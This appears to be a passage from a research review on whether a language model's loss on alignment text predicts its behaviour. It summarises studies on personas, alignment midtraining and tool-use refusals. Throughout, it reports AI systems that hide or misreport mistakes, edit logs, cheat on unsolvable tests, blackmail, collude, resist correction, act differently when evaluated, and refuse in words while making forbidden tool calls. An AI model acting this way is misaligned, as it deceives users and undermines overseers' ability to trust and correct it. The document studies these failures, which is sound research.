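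The gap returned when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to supply the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. Loss on the original sentences rose as the models stopped supplying the facts, so in this case it tracked the ability to supply the facts rather than the ability to recognise them. This is evidence for using loss to predict answers, although the test was easy because no popular myth competed with the invented facts.

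When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training sentences with a new one, the models switched to the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. Training on true statements may therefore stop a model from stating a myth unprompted without stopping it from agreeing when a user brings the myth up. The researchers found similar gaps in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from different years, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

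Models don't always judge better than they generate. West and colleagues (2024) used "generative AI paradox" to describe a model that produces impressive output but does badly on questions about it. In *UQ* (2025), which tests models on unsolved questions, the gap between judging and generating widened as models became more capable, although adding two more models made the trend noisier. Researchers studying a model's honesty therefore need to measure what it says separately from what it accepts.

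### The case for scoring anyway

One problem with generated answers is that they are hard to judge. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies by hand to train and test a classifier before they could compare written answers with scored ones. Simple text matching was right 55% of the time, and a chat model not trained for the task 35%. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to judge truthfulness, and it agreed with people on 90 to 96% of answers from models it hadn't seen. But it had trouble with long answers and tended to misjudge qualified ones. Careful honest answers are often both, so a judge like this could penalise the behaviour researchers want to encourage.

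Scoring avoids this because the researcher already knows which answer is true. It also works on base models that don't reliably answer questions.

Scoring can also detect tendencies that rarely appear in samples. If a model gives a particular false answer one time in a thousand, a researcher would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Scoring the answer gives its probability directly. If a change in training data makes the answer ten times as likely, its log-probability rises by 2.3 nats, which is easy to see even though the model still gives the answer only 1% of the time. This matters for rare but serious falsehoods, such as a model denying that it deleted a file.

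To use this advantage, researchers have to guess the wording of the falsehood in advance. They also need to look at the raw probabilities, because a rise from one in a billion to one in a million adds 6.9 nats to the log-probability of an answer that users will still almost never see.

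## Descriptions of well-behaved AI: predicting a character and acting as it

An assistant could write a refusal or an honest answer in its own role, but a story about an AI system describes another character. Suppose a held-out passage reads: "The coding agent realised that it had deleted the wrong folder. It told the engineer at once." A model with a low loss on this passage has learned what to expect of the AI in the story. To admit the same mistake when it is the coding agent, the model also has to apply that knowledge to the role it is playing.

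*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with an example based on analytic philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about an actor called Brad Pitt. Even if the story mentions that the actor needs daily medication, Pitt won't look for any until he suspects that he is that actor. He lacks self-locating knowledge. A model can similarly learn a lot about well-behaved AI systems without using that information when it writes as one.

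### Owning up in a story and in a chat

Suppose a model can write an AI system as either a conscientious character or an evasive one. The probability that the AI owns up is then

p(owns up | context) = Σ_k p(k | context) × p(owns up | k)

where k is the character. The context can be the story, or a chat in which the model writes the assistant's replies. In this invented example, the conscientious character owns up 60% of the time and the evasive one 10%. The opening of the story gives the conscientious character a weight of 90%, but the chat gives it only 20%.

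| Model | Owns up in the story | Loss on owning up in the story (nats) | Owns up in the chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55% | 0.60 | 20% |
| Conscientious character now owns up 90% of the time | 82% | 0.20 | 26% |
| Chat now gives that character a weight of 90% | 55% | 0.60 | 55% |
| Both changes | 82% | 0.20 | 82% |

When the model learns more about the character, its loss on the story falls by two-thirds, but the assistant's behavior hardly changes. Giving the character more weight in the chat nearly triples how often the assistant admits fault, without changing the loss on the story.

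A model with a low loss on stories about good AI systems can also have a low loss on stories about bad ones. A model trained on many thrillers should predict that the AI in a thriller will hide its mistake. Even a paired score that compares "It told the engineer at once" with "It edited the log to hide the deletion" measures only what the model predicts for that story.

### The persona account

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains how a character in the training data could affect an assistant. The researchers argue that a language model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, because predicting what people write requires some model of what they want and believe. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, don't claim the idea as their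 own and cite several earlier versions.

On this account, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. In the strictest version, fine-tuning on a reply gives more weight to the personas most likely to write it, much as reading a text does in Wolf and colleagues' formula.

This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. A malicious persona is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code unprompted, so training on such code makes the model more likely to act as a malicious persona. If the prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, the broad misalignment doesn't appear. Marks and colleagues argue that this is because following such a request is not evidence of malice.

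Descriptions of AI systems can be evidence too. A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it may draw on the AI characters it already knows. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged this response. They recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data.

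They also cite evidence from inside models. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how much a model behaves like an assistant, and this direction is already present before post-training.

If the account is right, a low loss on stories about good AI systems, like a low loss on refusals, is better evidence of what the model can write than of what the assistant will usually do.

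### What the account may leave out

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. On what they call the operating-system view, the model is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other extreme is the masked shoggoth, named after a fictional monster, in which the model has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism, or router, that chooses which persona to use.

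A router could mislead users even if every persona were honest. In one of their examples, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob for questions about those Olympics. Bob doesn't know the answer, so neither character lies. Such a model could have a very low loss on stories about honest AI systems, because the deception isn't part of any character.

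Some results count against the strictest version of the account. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. When the model continued the user's text, it chose the side assigned to the harmless problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed how the model wrote text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but note that other views also explain the result.

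They attribute some other uncharacteristic behaviour, such as contradicting itself about simple sums, to the model simulating the Assistant badly. That may be correct, but it makes the account harder to test, because poor simulation could explain almost any failure. They also expect that much more post-training could make personas less important, although they didn't notice this happening in 2025, when developers increased post-training substantially.

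### From a description to behaviour

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models can act on a description without seeing examples of the behaviour. They invented seven chatbots, each with a simple habit. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers incorrectly. They fine-tuned base models on sentences about these habits, then asked 100 questions per chatbot, with prompts that named the chatbot but not its habit.

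The first attempt failed. The researchers fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 300 copies of each description, and it behaved as described at most 6% of the time. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the scoring. One epoch of training worked better than five, even though the extra epochs almost certainly made the descriptions easier for the model to predict.

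When the researchers used ChatGPT to rephrase each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. In another version, they added examples of three other chatbots doing the tasks in their descriptions. Without paraphrases, these examples didn't raise accuracy above the untrained model's, but replacing a tenth of the repeated descriptions with paraphrases did. A data mixture with many different stories about a behaviour may therefore affect the assistant more than one that repeats a few, even if both give a low loss on similar stories.

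With paraphrases and examples combined, larger models did better in both the GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 families. Part of the improvement came from larger models being better at the tasks themselves, since small models also did worse when the prompt described the tasks.

Berglund and colleagues also asked the models what each chatbot does, using prompts that weren't in the training data. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions about as well as possible, but they improved less at acting on them. Loss on a description is closer to a test of recall than of behaviour, so it could reach its lowest level while the model still often failed to act as described.

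The task became harder when the prompt mentioned only "Latent's AI assistant". One set of documents said that the company Latent had released Pangolin, and another said that Pangolin answers in German, so the model had to combine the two. The best model scored 9%. Stories about well-behaved AI may require the model to make a similar connection, because the system in the story usually has a different name and job from the assistant.

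A model may also discount a description because of its source. In another experiment, two invented news outlets made conflicting claims about what chatbots do, and other training text showed which outlet was usually right. When one outlet was right 75% of the time, the model repeated that outlet's claims about new chatbots 92% of the time. The experiment tested only recall, and early attempts to test behaviour were inconclusive. But the result suggests a model could learn to predict stories about AI without treating them as reliable information about real AI systems.

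Descriptions can also influence later training. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for film reviews. A positive review earned up to 1 point, and any answer in German earned 10 more. After 500 steps, the model answered in German 88% of the time. An otherwise similar model that hadn't trained on the descriptions of Pangolin never found the larger reward. After this training, the first model also tended to answer in German when the prompt named other chatbots.

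These experiments used older models, small artificial datasets and mostly familiar tasks. Marks and colleagues describe a later result by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a version of Llama Nemotron on documents saying that it adds type hints, which are notes about the kind of data a program uses, only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. So a description can affect behaviour in a newer model too, at least when the documents describe that model by name.

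### The same model under two labels

How a model behaves also depends on which part of its training data the context resembles. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used this deliberately in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, with a method they call conditional training. A reward model scored pieces of the training text for how well they matched human preferences, and the language model learned to predict text given its score.

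*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which includes the same study, describes the labels. The researchers put a "good" marker before each sentence or line that scored above a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model therefore learned to write both kinds of text, and the "good" marker made it write the kind that people prefer.

Korbak and colleagues compared five training objectives on three tasks. Conditional training gave one of the best trade-offs between following human preferences and keeping the model's abilities. Using feedback during pretraining worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback.

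The measured loss therefore depends on the label. Suppose such a model writes an insult in 1% of its replies under the good label and 40% under the bad one. Staying polite then has a loss of 0.01 nats under the good label and 0.51 under the bad one. A researcher who scores polite text only under the good label will learn nothing about how the model behaves under the bad one.

Leaving the label out may also give a misleading result. *Aligning language models with human preferences* suggests that conditional training appeared to reduce the model's abilities because the test text, unlike the training text, had no markers. Similarly, a model trained on labelled text could have a high loss on unlabelled alignment text and still behave well when the label is present.

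An ordinary assistant has no "good" label, but its chat format can have a similar effect. If the good behaviour in the training data always appears in short stories, the model may associate it with stories and not with chat.

### Writing a persona into pretraining

Minder and colleagues tried to create that association by adding short first-person comments in the assistant's voice to the pretraining data. They had a language model read part of a web document and comment on it based on a constitution. This constitution is a list of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty and harm. The researchers inserted each comment, which they call a reflection, after a marker for the assistant.

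They added reflections to about 10% of the documents. Half of this text, measured in tokens, came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the other half from a random sample of harmless ones. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training data.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. At each size they compared five treatments:

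- no reflections
- no reflections, and no training on the harmful documents
- reflections throughout pretraining
- reflections only in midtraining
- reflections at both stages

The model with reflections throughout and the one with reflections only in midtraining learned from the same tokens. In midtraining, the annotated documents appeared a second time, but only the reflections counted towards the loss. All the models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations, with the assistant's replies rewritten to express the constitution's values.

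One test presented dilemmas with two possible actions. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The researchers counted how often each model chose an action labelled risky, such as deceiving people or seeking power. Another test, which the researchers wrote themselves, offered four actions, only one of which followed the constitution.

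The table shows how much better the models with reflections throughout pretraining did, in percentage points.

| Compared with | Test | 1.7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reflections only in midtraining | Avoiding risky actions | about 4 | 19 |
| Reflections only in midtraining | Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |
| No reflections | Avoiding risky actions | about 2 | 18 |
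| No reflections | Hard questions about the constitution | about 6 | 18 |

Early reflections helped much more at the larger scale. A team that tested this data only on the small models might have concluded that it barely changed results on the dilemmas. But only two scales were tested, and the larger models also had five times as much training data, so the results don't separate the effect of model size from the effect of more data. The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs, which could be large.

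Early and late reflections differed in more than timing. The special midtraining stage replaced the normal end of pretraining and took nearly three times as many steps. But the model with reflections at both stages went through the same midtraining and kept the early advantage, so the extra steps probably don't explain the result.

The benefit also didn't extend to every test. The model with no reflections made the fewest risky choices on dilemmas about whether an AI should resist human correction. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers from a model, reflections in midtraining alone worked at least as well as reflections throughout.

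### A difference that appears after post-training

Before post-training, the 3-billion-parameter models behaved similarly. The one with reflections throughout pretraining chose the action that followed the constitution 52.1% of the time, compared with 49.3% for the one with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the same post-training, the scores rose to 66.7% and 55.2%, and the gap in risky choices grew from 2.8 points to 18.2.

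Minder and colleagues call the missing step persona binding. Post-training has to connect the assistant with the persona the model learned in pretraining. When they used the same prompts with the original replies instead of the rewritten ones, the special benefit of early reflections on risky choices did not appear. It mattered that the replies expressed similar values in a similar way, while using the same assistant marker in pretraining and post-training made little difference.

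This is a problem for researchers who want to choose data by scoring base models. These base models had already learned from the reflections, but a direct test of their choices showed almost none of the later benefit. The test's format may partly explain this, since the questions were given as plain text, which may not have evoked the persona from the reflections.

Another experiment shows that the assistant retained something learned in pretraining. The rewritten replies cite articles of the constitution by number. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited it, then tested the models on prompts where the article was relevant. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never did. The model could only have learned these citations in pretraining, although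 citing a principle is weaker evidence than following it.

The voice of the reflections mattered too. When Minder and colleagues rewrote them in the third person in tests on the smaller models, the resulting model's score on the constitution test was close to that of the model with no reflections. Replacing the reflections with summaries of the documents gave a similar result. This suggests that describing good values is less effective than expressing them in the voice the assistant will later use.

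That evidence is limited, though. At the small scale, the best model scored only 37% on this test and the model without reflections scored 26%, while guessing would give 25%. The researchers didn't repeat the third-person test on the larger models, which benefited more from reflections. Third-person comments on web pages also differ from stories about AI systems, and Tice and colleagues found that documents about how AI systems behave can change the finished assistant.

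### What the value tests measured

The tests of values and of the constitution used log-probabilities because small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The results show which answer a model gave a higher probability, not what it would do in a conversation. In the jailbreak tests, the models wrote replies and a judge model scored them. Early reflections did better than late ones on the probability-based tests but not on the jailbreak tests.

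The scoring needed care even so. Asked for the letter of an answer, the small models chose the first one listed about 95% of the time, whatever it said. To correct for this, Minder and colleagues showed each question in four orders, so that every action appeared once in each position, and added up the log-probabilities:

score of an action = Σ_r log p(the letter beside that action in order r)

A much larger model, tested as a check, scored 92.5% by this method and 90.8% when it wrote the letter itself. The similar scores support the method, but they don't show what a 3-billion-parameter model would do without a list of options.

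After fine-tuning on chemistry texts, the model with early reflections gave only 13.5% of its probability to the four answer letters, down from 59.9%, because it had started to answer in sentences. It scored 40.1% on the constitution test, but more than 55% when the researchers had it complete a sentence about the best course of action instead of choosing a letter. The change in prompt alone raised the score by about 15 points, a larger difference than early reflections had made to the overall score.

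Minder and colleagues don't report the loss on held-out reflections, so their study doesn't directly test whether perplexity predicts behaviour. They tracked the loss on about 10,000 held-out post-training conversations, but only to monitor training. Comparing the two models trained on the same reflections would be a useful test. The model whose training ended with the reflections would probably predict new ones at least as well as the other, yet it made risky choices far more often. If so, choosing the model with the lower loss would have meant choosing the one that behaved worse.

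### Testing one decision in several voices

Researchers can partly check whether a model has connected a character with the assistant by presenting the same decision in different forms. The deleted folder could appear in a story, in an AI system's first-person account, and in a chat where the model has just deleted the folder and must write the next message. For each form, researchers compute the log-odds of admitting the mistake versus hiding it.

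Suppose the original model's log-odds of owning up rather than hiding are 0.2 in the story and −1.4 in the chat. Mixture A raises these to 3.0 and −1.0, and mixture B raises them to 1.0 and 1.2. A researcher who scored only the stories would wrongly choose A. If owning up and hiding are the only options, A's assistant owns up 27% of the time, compared with 77% for B's.

Even if two base models score the same in the chat format, their training data may still have different effects later, as it did in Minder and colleagues' experiment. It is therefore safer to repeat the comparison after briefly post-training both models in the same way, on replies like those the finished assistant will learn from.

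## From forced choices to chat and agent behaviour

Researchers often test small models with forced choices, in which the model picks between given answers. A model that prefers admitting a mistake in such a test may still hide one when it writes freely or controls a computer. The value of forced-choice results therefore depends on how far an effect carries over to more realistic settings.

The table orders five measurements by their distance from the training text. Its example is the coding agent that deleted the wrong folder, in a hypothetical case where researchers have trained a model on documents about AI systems that report this kind of mistake.

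| Measurement | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Loss on similar documents | How well the model predicts a new article about an AI agent that reports deleting a folder |
| Forced choice, covered scenario | The model has deleted a folder and must choose between (A) reporting it and (B) hiding it |
| Forced choice, new scenario | The model has sent a private file to the wrong customer and gets the same two options |
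| Free chat | A user asks why the folder is missing, and the model writes its own answer |
| Action with tools | The model deletes the folder while doing a task, and could then message the engineer or edit the log |

A forced choice requires the model to apply the description to its own role, but the prompt still includes the good answer. In chat, the model has to come up with that answer itself. When it uses tools, the model also has to act on the answer, perhaps many steps into a task that rewards something else.

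Even if each measurement agrees fairly well with the next, the first and last may not agree. Suppose researchers test many models with three measurements. If the correlation is r₁₂ between the first and second and r₂₃ between the second and third, the correlation between the first and third can be anywhere in the range

r₁₂r₂₃ ± √((1 − r₁₂²)(1 − r₂₃²))

If one measurement correlates at 0.7 with a second, and the second correlates at 0.7 with a third, the correlation between the first and third can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. If the mismatches at each step are unrelated, it is the product, 0.49, and with a correlation of 0.7 at each of the four steps in the table, it would fall to 0.24. Researchers therefore need to test measurements that are several steps apart directly against each other.

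### Forced choices on covered and new scenarios

Tice and colleagues measured how documents about AI affect a language model's forced choices. They gave writings on AI safety to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and had it write 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, a model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly serve its own.

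Of these scenarios, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts. For each one, other language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI system faces a similar situation and acts well or badly. The documents included research papers, news stories, lectures and science fiction, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them.

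The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, before and after post-training. The post-training figures are for prompts without a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation.

| Training data | Article scenarios, base model | Textbook scenarios, base model | Article scenarios, post-trained | Textbook scenarios, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
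| Unfiltered text | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Unfiltered text plus misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Unfiltered text plus aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

In the base models, documents about aligned AI had a large effect that extended to the textbook scenarios. Documents about misaligned AI had a smaller effect, and only on the scenarios they covered. Filtering out text about AI also helped, but much less than adding good examples.

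Each base-model prompt told the model that it was an AI, listed the actions as A and B, and stopped just before the answer letter. The researchers averaged the results over four layouts and both orders of the options. To teach the models the format, they included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining and repeated them as conversations in post-training. This training makes it less likely that a bad score simply reflects confusion about the format, but it also means that the results come from models with a lot of practice at answering multiple-choice questions, which conversation rarely requires.

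Because scores are averaged over both orders of the options, a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%, whatever its values. The model trained on unfiltered text had the strongest tendency to pick one position, so its 45% may partly reflect that tendency.

The textbook scenarios were new but not very different, since the same model wrote both sets in the same format and on many of the same themes. Tice and colleagues also tried two sets of fiction about good AI characters. One set, of about 880 million tokens, consisted of classic novels rewritten to include a loyal AI companion. Both sets worked much less well than the targeted documents. The researchers suggest that the targeted documents may have worked better mainly because they resembled the test scenarios. Many of the tokens in novels also go to plot and scenery, and small models may have difficulty applying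 lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions.

### Post-training changes the ranking

The model trained on misaligned-AI documents made the most misaligned choices before post-training, but afterwards it made fewer than the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The model trained on aligned-AI documents got slightly worse, which they attribute to post-training data that focused on misuse by people rather than on deception or power-seeking by AI systems.

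The timing of the documents mattered too.

| When the model saw the aligned-AI documents | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 9% | 13% |
| Only in midtraining | 6% | 24% |
| Only in a final billion tokens of extra training | 1% | 15% |

These figures are for the article scenarios. A researcher choosing between the first two models by their base scores would pick the one trained on the documents only in midtraining, but that model made nearly twice as many misaligned choices as the other after post-training. The forced-choice test could therefore rank two models in the wrong order even when the later test used the same scenarios.

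The ranking didn't always reverse. Misaligned-AI documents in the final billion tokens raised misaligned choices to 74% in the base model, and the rate was still 46% after post-training, compared with 35% for the unfiltered model. The researchers trained only one model per condition, so some smaller differences may be due to chance variation between training runs. A system prompt asking the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered the rate for nearly every model, to 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the one that saw aligned-AI documents throughout.

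### Would the loss have predicted these choices?

Tice and colleagues mainly compared models by their choices rather than by their loss on held-out documents. Their results show that training on documents of this kind can change a model's choices, but they don't show that the model with the lowest loss on new documents would make the best choices.

There is reason to doubt that perplexity on alignment text would predict behaviour. The aligned and misaligned documents covered the same situations in the same formats, so training on either set would probably make the model better at predicting both. Yet training on the aligned set lowered misaligned choices to 9%, while training on the misaligned set raised them to 51%. Low loss on aligned-AI documents alone might mainly show that a model had read about these situations. Comparing the model's loss on good and bad endings to the same document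 would be a better test.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide closer evidence in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained experimental Claude models on different mixtures of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. They then fine-tuned each model on a small set of chat transcripts. Models that recalled facts about the constitution better also did better on open-ended questions about values and on a blackmail test. Recall and loss are different measures, but both depend on how well a model has learned the documents' content.

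This correlation suggests that a measure of learning could help compare models trained on similar documents. But some models had trained on more tokens than others, which could improve both recall and behaviour even if recall doesn't generally predict behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning improved recall without improving scores on the open-ended questions. A measure that works for comparing document mixtures may therefore not work for following a model through later training.

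### The same documents in a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested Tice and colleagues' documents in a more realistic training process. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI and another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and left a third copy unchanged.

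The researchers then trained all three copies to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents. The finished models had similar general abilities. The researchers prompted them to reason before answering or acting.

As expected, the model trained on aligned-AI documents did best on the forced choices, followed by the one without extra documents and then the one trained on misaligned-AI documents. But the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook scenarios.

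The researchers then gave the models seven chat tests. One continued real ChatGPT conversations that tended to lead to deception, while others tested whether the models followed OpenAI's behaviour rules, gave harmful advice or removed safety checks. On five of the seven, the model trained on aligned documents scored about the same as the one trained on misaligned documents. It did better on a blackmail scenario but worse on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the model without extra documents.

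So for chat, reading about AI alignment may have mattered more than whether the AI in the documents behaved well. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made alignment failures more salient to the model, perhaps helping it learn good behaviour during reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why their model trained on documents about misaligned AI improved so much after post-training. OpenAI also raises the less encouraging possibility that the documents made the models better at recognising tests.

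The agent tests included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly, so a model could pass their tests only by cheating. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The aligned-document model did best on tests of collusion and falsified logs but worst on a test of checking long documents. Since each condition had one training run, these results can't rule out a modest effect.

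OpenAI did not report the models' loss on held-out documents either. Its results show that an advantage on forced choices can disappear in chat and agent tests. A low loss could therefore have predicted the forced choices but been a poor predictor of the chat and agent results.

### Comparing the two designs

Both studies found an effect on forced choices, and only OpenAI tested chat and tool use, so the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They also differed in several other ways.

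| | 6.9-billion-parameter models | Model similar to o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens of synthetic documents | About 5.5 billion, or 500 million in the late-stage versions | 340 million |
| When the model saw them | Throughout base training, or near its end | After standard pretraining |
| Other text in the same stage | Yes | No |
| Post-training | Conversations and preference pairs, including safety examples | Reasoning, mathematics and coding, without safety examples |

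OpenAI suggests that its dose may have been too small or come too late. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because in the original study 500 million tokens added near the end of training greatly changed the models' choices. But a model that has already learned from far more text might need a larger dose. Reinforcement learning is another possible cause. More of it improved scores on every chat test except blackmail, and its effect outweighed that of the documents. Testing a single model with both kinds of post-training would help separate these explanations.

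The choice of documents may also matter. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by combining documents about Claude's constitution with stories about admirable AI characters, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The effect lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. OpenAI also found that aligned documents did better than misaligned ones on blackmail, so the two developers agree on the one behaviour they tested in a similar way.

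Kutasov and colleagues also found that training data very different from a test can work better than data that closely resembles it. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to their agent tests, with carefully written good responses, which reduced misaligned actions to about 1%. They got a similar result from 3 million tokens of conversations, without tools, in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The researchers think the conversations worked because they taught the model reasons for acting well rather than only the right action.

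Later training can also undo an improvement. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), training on documents and conversations reduced how often models lied on factual questions in MASK, an honesty test. After reinforcement learning based on a constitution, the rate of lying returned almost to its original level.

### When chat stays the same and choices change

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can override a motive learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers that follow a charter based on qualifications and fairness, and another described dispatchers that maximise profit.

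The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens that taught it about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when they replaced 164 of those assignments with examples of choosing profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%.

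In chat tests, both versions were about equally likely to claim to prefer following rules to making a profit. They also knew the charter's clauses equally well, so loss on documents about the charter would probably not have revealed the difference between them either. To see it, a researcher had to give them an assignment in which the motives conflicted.

The reversal is less surprising than it seems from the token counts, because the 164 examples showed the exact decision that the researchers later tested. Most conditions also had only one training run. But developers can't be sure that their own post-training data contains no such conflicts, and a few may be enough to change what a model does.

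The effect also depended on the type of post-training. In a smaller model, learning about the charter raised the rate of following it by 34 percentage points with fine-tuning on examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning and no written reasoning. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter and still chose the cheaper crew.

Rules also carried over better when post-training demonstrated them. The researchers taught GLM-4.5-Air all seven clauses through documents but used only five in fine-tuning. It followed the other two 53% of the time, which is far from reliable but better than the 19% for a model that wasn't trained on the documents. The researchers also cite Cho and colleagues (2026), who found that training on documents about a constitution helped, but less when a model had to resist pressure.

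### Refusing in text and acting through tools

A model may refuse a request in words and still carry it out with tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six leading models from early 2026 in simulated workplaces such as a drug company and a law firm. The models had tools for reading records and exporting files, and a user tried to get them to access forbidden data. They checked separately whether the model attempted a forbidden tool call and whether its final message refused the request.

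Each scenario was run with three system prompts. The first was neutral, the second told the model to check that each action was authorised, and the third encouraged it to use tools. The table gives results for the first two.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, safety prompt | Refused but attempted a forbidden call, neutral prompt | Refused but attempted a forbidden call, safety prompt |
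| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

With the safety prompt, the models refused in text but attempted a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs. A low rate of such cases doesn't mean a model is safe, because a model that never refuses would have none. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is also useful. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with one, compared with 7% of Claude's.

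Claude's high score in the first column mostly reflects how rarely it used tools. With the neutral prompt, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time.

Some of the apparent contradictions may be less serious than they seem. The researchers judged refusal from the message a model wrote after its tool calls had ended, so a model could have looked up the data, realised that it was private and then refused to share it. In a third of the runs, the software blocked forbidden calls and told the model so, which could have led to a refusal. The researchers also counted some calls as forbidden when the user had made a legitimate request, in 3.8% of their control runs and in 14.2% of DeepSeek's.

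These problems affect the size of the gap, but a model that refuses after opening private records has still accessed them. A model with tools can begin its turn with a forbidden tool call and write "I can't help with that" only afterwards. If refusals are scored by their first few words, the log-odds of refusing against complying would miss this unless the researcher counted the start of a forbidden call as complying.

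## Using the measure in data-mixture experiments

A team that wants to add alignment text to a large model's pretraining data has to decide which kind to add and how much. The usual approach is to train several small models that differ only in the mixture proportion. For example, the team might train models with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each, with alignment text replacing ordinary web text for 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 1% of the tokens.

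The team then plots two curves against the proportion. One shows the loss on held-out alignment text, and the other shows how often the model behaves as intended, for example by refusing harmful requests. If the loss reliably predicted the behaviour, the team could skip measuring behaviour in later experiments.

### Data mixing laws

The loss curve is fairly easy to predict. In *Data Mixing Laws*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that for models of the same size, trained for the same number of steps, loss follows the formula

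L_i = c_i + k_i exp( Σ_j t_ij r_j )

Here L_i is the loss on held-out text from source i, and r_j is the share of training tokens from source j. Researchers estimate the other values from models they have already trained. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no change in the mixture can remove. The value t_ij describes how training on source j affects the loss on source i, and is negative if the training lowers that loss.

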